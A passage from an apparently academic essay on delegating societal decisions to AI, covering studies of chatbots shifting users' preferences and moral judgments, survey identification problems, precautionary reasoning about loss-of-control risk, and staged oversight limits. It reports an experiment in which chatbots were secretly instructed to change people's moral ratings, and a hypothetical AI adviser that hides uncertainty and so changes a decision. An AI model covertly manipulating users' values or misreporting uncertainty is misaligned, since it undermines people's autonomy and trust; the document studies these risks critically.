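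| Topic of conversation | Would choose AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Every participant used AI, so the study can't show how a month without it would have affected them. But the group that discussed impersonal topics hardly changed, which suggests that the personal conversations caused the change. The study also asked participants whom they would turn to, rather than recording whom they did turn to, and most said they would still choose a human.

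Shi and colleagues found a larger difference in two experiments, in which they randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to the stranger. The effect also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human.

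Not all of this is a change in values. Participants who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected. Someone who discovers that a chatbot is a good listener may still want the same things from a listener, which in Elster's terms would be learning rather than adaptation. The experiments don't separate learning from adaptation.

Moral judgments are closer to what people value. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Each person then discussed four cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that talked about something neutral. The persuasive chatbot pushed ratings above the midpoint down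 and ratings below it up.

Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the ratings that the chatbot had pushed down averaged 7.48 before the conversation, 6.98 straight after it and 6.81 at the follow-up. Only 26 people had ratings for it to push up, and those averaged 3.19, 4.44 and 4.67 at the same three points. The changes during the two weeks after the conversation were not statistically significant, so the study shows only that the effect lasted.

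Very high and very low ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again, which could look like persuasion in this design. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Participants liked the two chatbots equally and found them equally convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that nobody noticed the attempt to persuade them.

Chatbots in ordinary use don't usually have instructions to change people's morals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where both lead researchers worked. They looked for conversations that might lead users to believe falsehoods, hand over moral judgments or act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent messages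 that Claude had written for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone valued before a conversation or did after it. They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Surveys of how people like living with AI may therefore be unreliable, since people may approve of conversations that weaken their judgment.

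These studies don't narrow the range of plausible values for p. The experiments lasted a month at most and didn't measure attitudes to self-government, and no one has studied people living under AI authority that they can't easily leave. But the studies are evidence against using the same p for every option. Suppose p is 0.45 under limited delegation. Broad delegation then has the higher expected value if living under it raises p above 0.48. In the group that discussed personal topics, the share who would choose an AI rose by almost 12 percentage points in a month. Attitudes to self-government may be much more stable, but a shift a third as large would be enough to change the best option. The experiment on moral judgments also suggests that whoever configures an AI system could move p in either direction.

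### Would a more capable AI remove the uncertainty?

Villiger doubted that a better AI system could work out p for individual choices, because the data that matter don't exist. Economists call a similar difficulty with surveys an *identification problem*, meaning a gap in knowledge that doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

Suppose researchers survey people who live with AI-made decisions. Only 30% answer, and 60% of those hold G. If s is the share who hold G among the people who didn't answer, the share in the whole population is

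$$0.3\times0.6+0.7\,s$$

Since s could be anything from 0 to 1, the true figure could lie anywhere from 0.18 to 0.88. Asking ten times as many people won't narrow this range if 70% of them still don't answer. Manski set out the calculation in 1989, and he and Dominitz later applied it to a US election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded, and 54.4% of those respondents supported Donald Trump. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

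To get a useful answer, researchers have to assume something about the people who are missing.

| Assumption about people who didn't answer | Share who hold G | Best in expected value |
|---|---|---|
| They are like those who did | 0.60 | Broad |
| They differ by at most 10 percentage points | 0.53 to 0.67 | Broad |
| They differ by at most 20 percentage points | 0.46 to 0.74 | Limited or broad |
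| None | 0.18 to 0.88 | Any of the three |

Machine-learning methods usually fill such gaps by assuming that, given enough background information, the missing cases resemble the observed ones. More background information doesn't guarantee this, because people who hate having AI make decisions about them may be the ones who avoid the survey or have already left.

There are no data on broad delegation to AI by a whole society. Nobody can observe the same society both with and without it, so even a society that tried it could only guess what its people would otherwise have come to value. A more capable AI system might find better assumptions than people have, or design trials that supply some of the missing observations. But greater intelligence mostly helps in drawing conclusions from evidence, and here there is hardly any.

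Ji worries that AI will hide this gap instead of closing it. A probability or ranking can make a future look settled when nobody knows what it will be like to become the person who lives it. In one of his examples, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the training valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs that the training leads to.

In the running example, suppose the evidence supports only a range for p from 0.46 to 0.74, but an AI adviser reports 0.6. Stewart's rule recommends limited delegation given the range but broad delegation given the single figure, so the adviser would have changed the decision just by leaving out the uncertainty.

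Ji wants AI systems to state what they can't know, which values their advice presupposes and which alternatives it makes less visible. He thinks a margin of error isn't enough, because it describes uncertainty about the prediction but not about how to value the result. His argument is conceptual, and he doesn't measure how often people are misled. He expects the danger to be greatest for people with few other advisers and little room for mistakes, so a government with its own experts may be better protected than an individual user.

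### Precaution, one decision at a time

A precautionary rule asks only whether a very serious harm is likely enough to worry about. Vredenburgh (2025) points out in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that the rule's answer can depend on how many decisions are considered together. One more AI system adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so the rule is likely to favour introducing it. But the rule would probably recommend caution if it were applied to all decisions to develop and use advanced AI taken together.

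Suppose a government forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of causing an irreversible loss of control. It considers 100 proposals for delegating to AI, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing that loss. The rule permits all of them, but the chance that at least one causes the loss is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

Stefánsson's result about chemicals has the same structure, since the principle may allow each chemical separately but forbid them together. Vredenburgh adds that the principle does not specify which grouping to use. The chooser also cannot look for a policy that passes on every grouping, because different groupings lead to opposite recommendations. Two officials could therefore agree on all the probabilities and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

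The problem is worst for harms that build up slowly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks, in which advanced AI causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative ones, in which smaller disruptions add up until they cross a critical threshold. Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. For years banks held less and less cash, but a bank in trouble could borrow from the others, so no failure prompted stricter rules until the whole system was fragile. A society that waits for a serious accident before limiting AI might likewise get no warning. Central banks now run stress tests, and Vredenburgh suggests developing something similar for AI. A hospital network could switch off AI scheduling for a day every few months to check whether its staff could manage without it.

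Vredenburgh was commenting on work by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who reply that an ideal decision-maker could still apply the principle. They argue that each year of AI development makes later development more likely and harder to undo, and that the decision-maker should count this in that year's risk. The total risk will also pass the permitted level at some point, even if nobody can tell when.

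This may be right about the ideal, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide on the next proposal. A rule that forbids delegation beyond a point nobody can identify is unlikely to stop anyone. A fixed cap on how many kinds of decision a hospital network may delegate would be arbitrary, but managers could tell when they had reached it.

Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will consider AI decisions together, given how they have handled climate change. That leaves the hope that an accident will be bad enough to prompt a ban without being a catastrophe. A regulator who kept safety rules loose for this purpose would be using the victims as a means to help others. Cappelen and colleagues answer that they only propose making use of accidents that happen anyway.

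### When people disagree and affect one another

The chooser in the running example is one person or one society with a single state of belief. People in a real society disagree, and how they combine their views can matter as much as the decision rule they use.

Suppose three citizens choose by expected value and have credences in G of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The first prefers refusing, the second limited delegation and the third broad delegation. If they average their credences, they get about 0.47, which favours limited delegation. If they vote on the options in pairs, limited delegation beats each of the others by two votes to one. Limited delegation is never anyone's last choice by expected value, at any credence, so the citizen with the middle credence always decides the vote. If two of the three had credences above 0.5, broad delegation would win.

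They could also treat the three credences as a range and use gamma-maximin. They would then act on the lowest credence, 0.1, and refuse. This gives the most pessimistic citizen a veto, which is hard to justify if the other two have better evidence.

Citizens may also agree about p but differ in how cautious they are. At p = 0.6, someone who uses expected value wants broad delegation, someone who uses Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² wants limited delegation, and someone who uses maximin wants to refuse. More evidence for the same p wouldn't resolve their disagreement, but limited delegation would again win a vote.

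For a whole society, p = 0.6 can describe two different situations. There may be a 60% chance that everyone comes to hold G, or it may be certain that 60% of people will hold G and the rest B. Broad delegation has an expected value of 60 either way, but in the second case 40% of people are certain to get the worst outcome. Harsanyi's objection that maximin gives too much weight to unlikely disasters has less force when the disaster is certain and only the identity of its victims is unknown. Maximin still ignores how many people gain and how much, so this doesn't show that it is the right rule.

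Each group could decide for itself, so that people who hold G delegate and people who hold B don't. This works only if one group's choice doesn't affect the others. Kulveit and colleagues expect that it will, because as more of culture and public discussion passes through AI systems, people who avoid those systems will find it harder to take part. They compare this to the way people need lawyers to deal with the courts.

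The same thing happens between organisations and countries. Two hospital networks might both prefer that neither delegates broadly. But if broad delegation cuts costs, each can win patients by adopting it and loses patients if only its rival does. Both may then delegate broadly, though neither wanted that outcome. Cappelen and colleagues similarly argue that if Europe banned AI development, the United States and China would probably carry on, so the ban would do little to reduce the total harm. Countries without a ban could also expect faster growth, which would give others a reason to leave any agreement.

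The scores for a single society therefore depend on what other societies do. Limits that several societies adopt together can score better than limits that one adopts alone, but a decision rule for a single chooser can't bring about an agreement among them.

### What a limit looks like, and when it fails

For example, a state could let an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but limit it to a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

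This example shows how delegation can be limited. The system makes a narrow range of decisions, a person checks them, and the checks become lighter in stages. The choice is not transformative, though, because who prescribes an acne cream is unlikely to affect anyone's values.

Stages like these make sense when experience can show how safe the system is. If the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 decisions, the true error rate is probably below about 3%. After 500 decisions without one, it is probably below about 0.6%. The estimate improves because each patient is a separate test and doctors largely agree about what counts as an error. But a society goes through a change in its values only once, and people who hold G and people who hold B disagree about whether the result is an error.

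A limit on transformative delegation would therefore need other checks. Someone would have to find out whether the hospital network's staff could still do the work themselves. It would also help to ask people who had not lived with the system what they thought of its decisions, since their values would have changed less.

Any limit can fail if reviewers approve everything or forget how to do the work. Limits on transformative choices can also fail because later users no longer want them. After ten years of AI scheduling, the hospital's staff might still have the right and the skill to overturn the AI's decisions but see no point in doing so. Shi and colleagues observed a mild version of this. After a month of conversations with ChatGPT, fewer people wanted a human to talk to about personal issues, and a guarantee that one will be available means less to those who no longer do.

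Someone who holds G would say that nothing had gone wrong, while someone who holds B would say that the limit failed just when people needed it. Those who set the limit can't know beforehand whether people will later become indifferent because they have learned that the system is good or because they have got used to having no real alternative.

They can choose limits that don't depend on anyone wanting to use them, such as delegation that lapses unless renewed, or a rule that staff run the hospital without AI for one week each year. Ji also proposes that institutions keep records of the assumptions behind AI recommendations and help people return to paths that the recommendations led them away from. But later voters who hold G can repeal all of this. Preventing repeal would also have a drawback, because limited delegation is worth 30 points less to those voters than broad delegation.

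If a limit can't last, the only options are refusing and broad delegation. The rules that favoured limited delegation then no longer all recommend the same option. With the same credences as in the table, minimax regret and approval voting now recommend broad delegation, as expected value already did. Gamma-maximin, the inertia rule, Stewart's rule, Buchak's rule and the catastrophe-first rule all recommend refusing.
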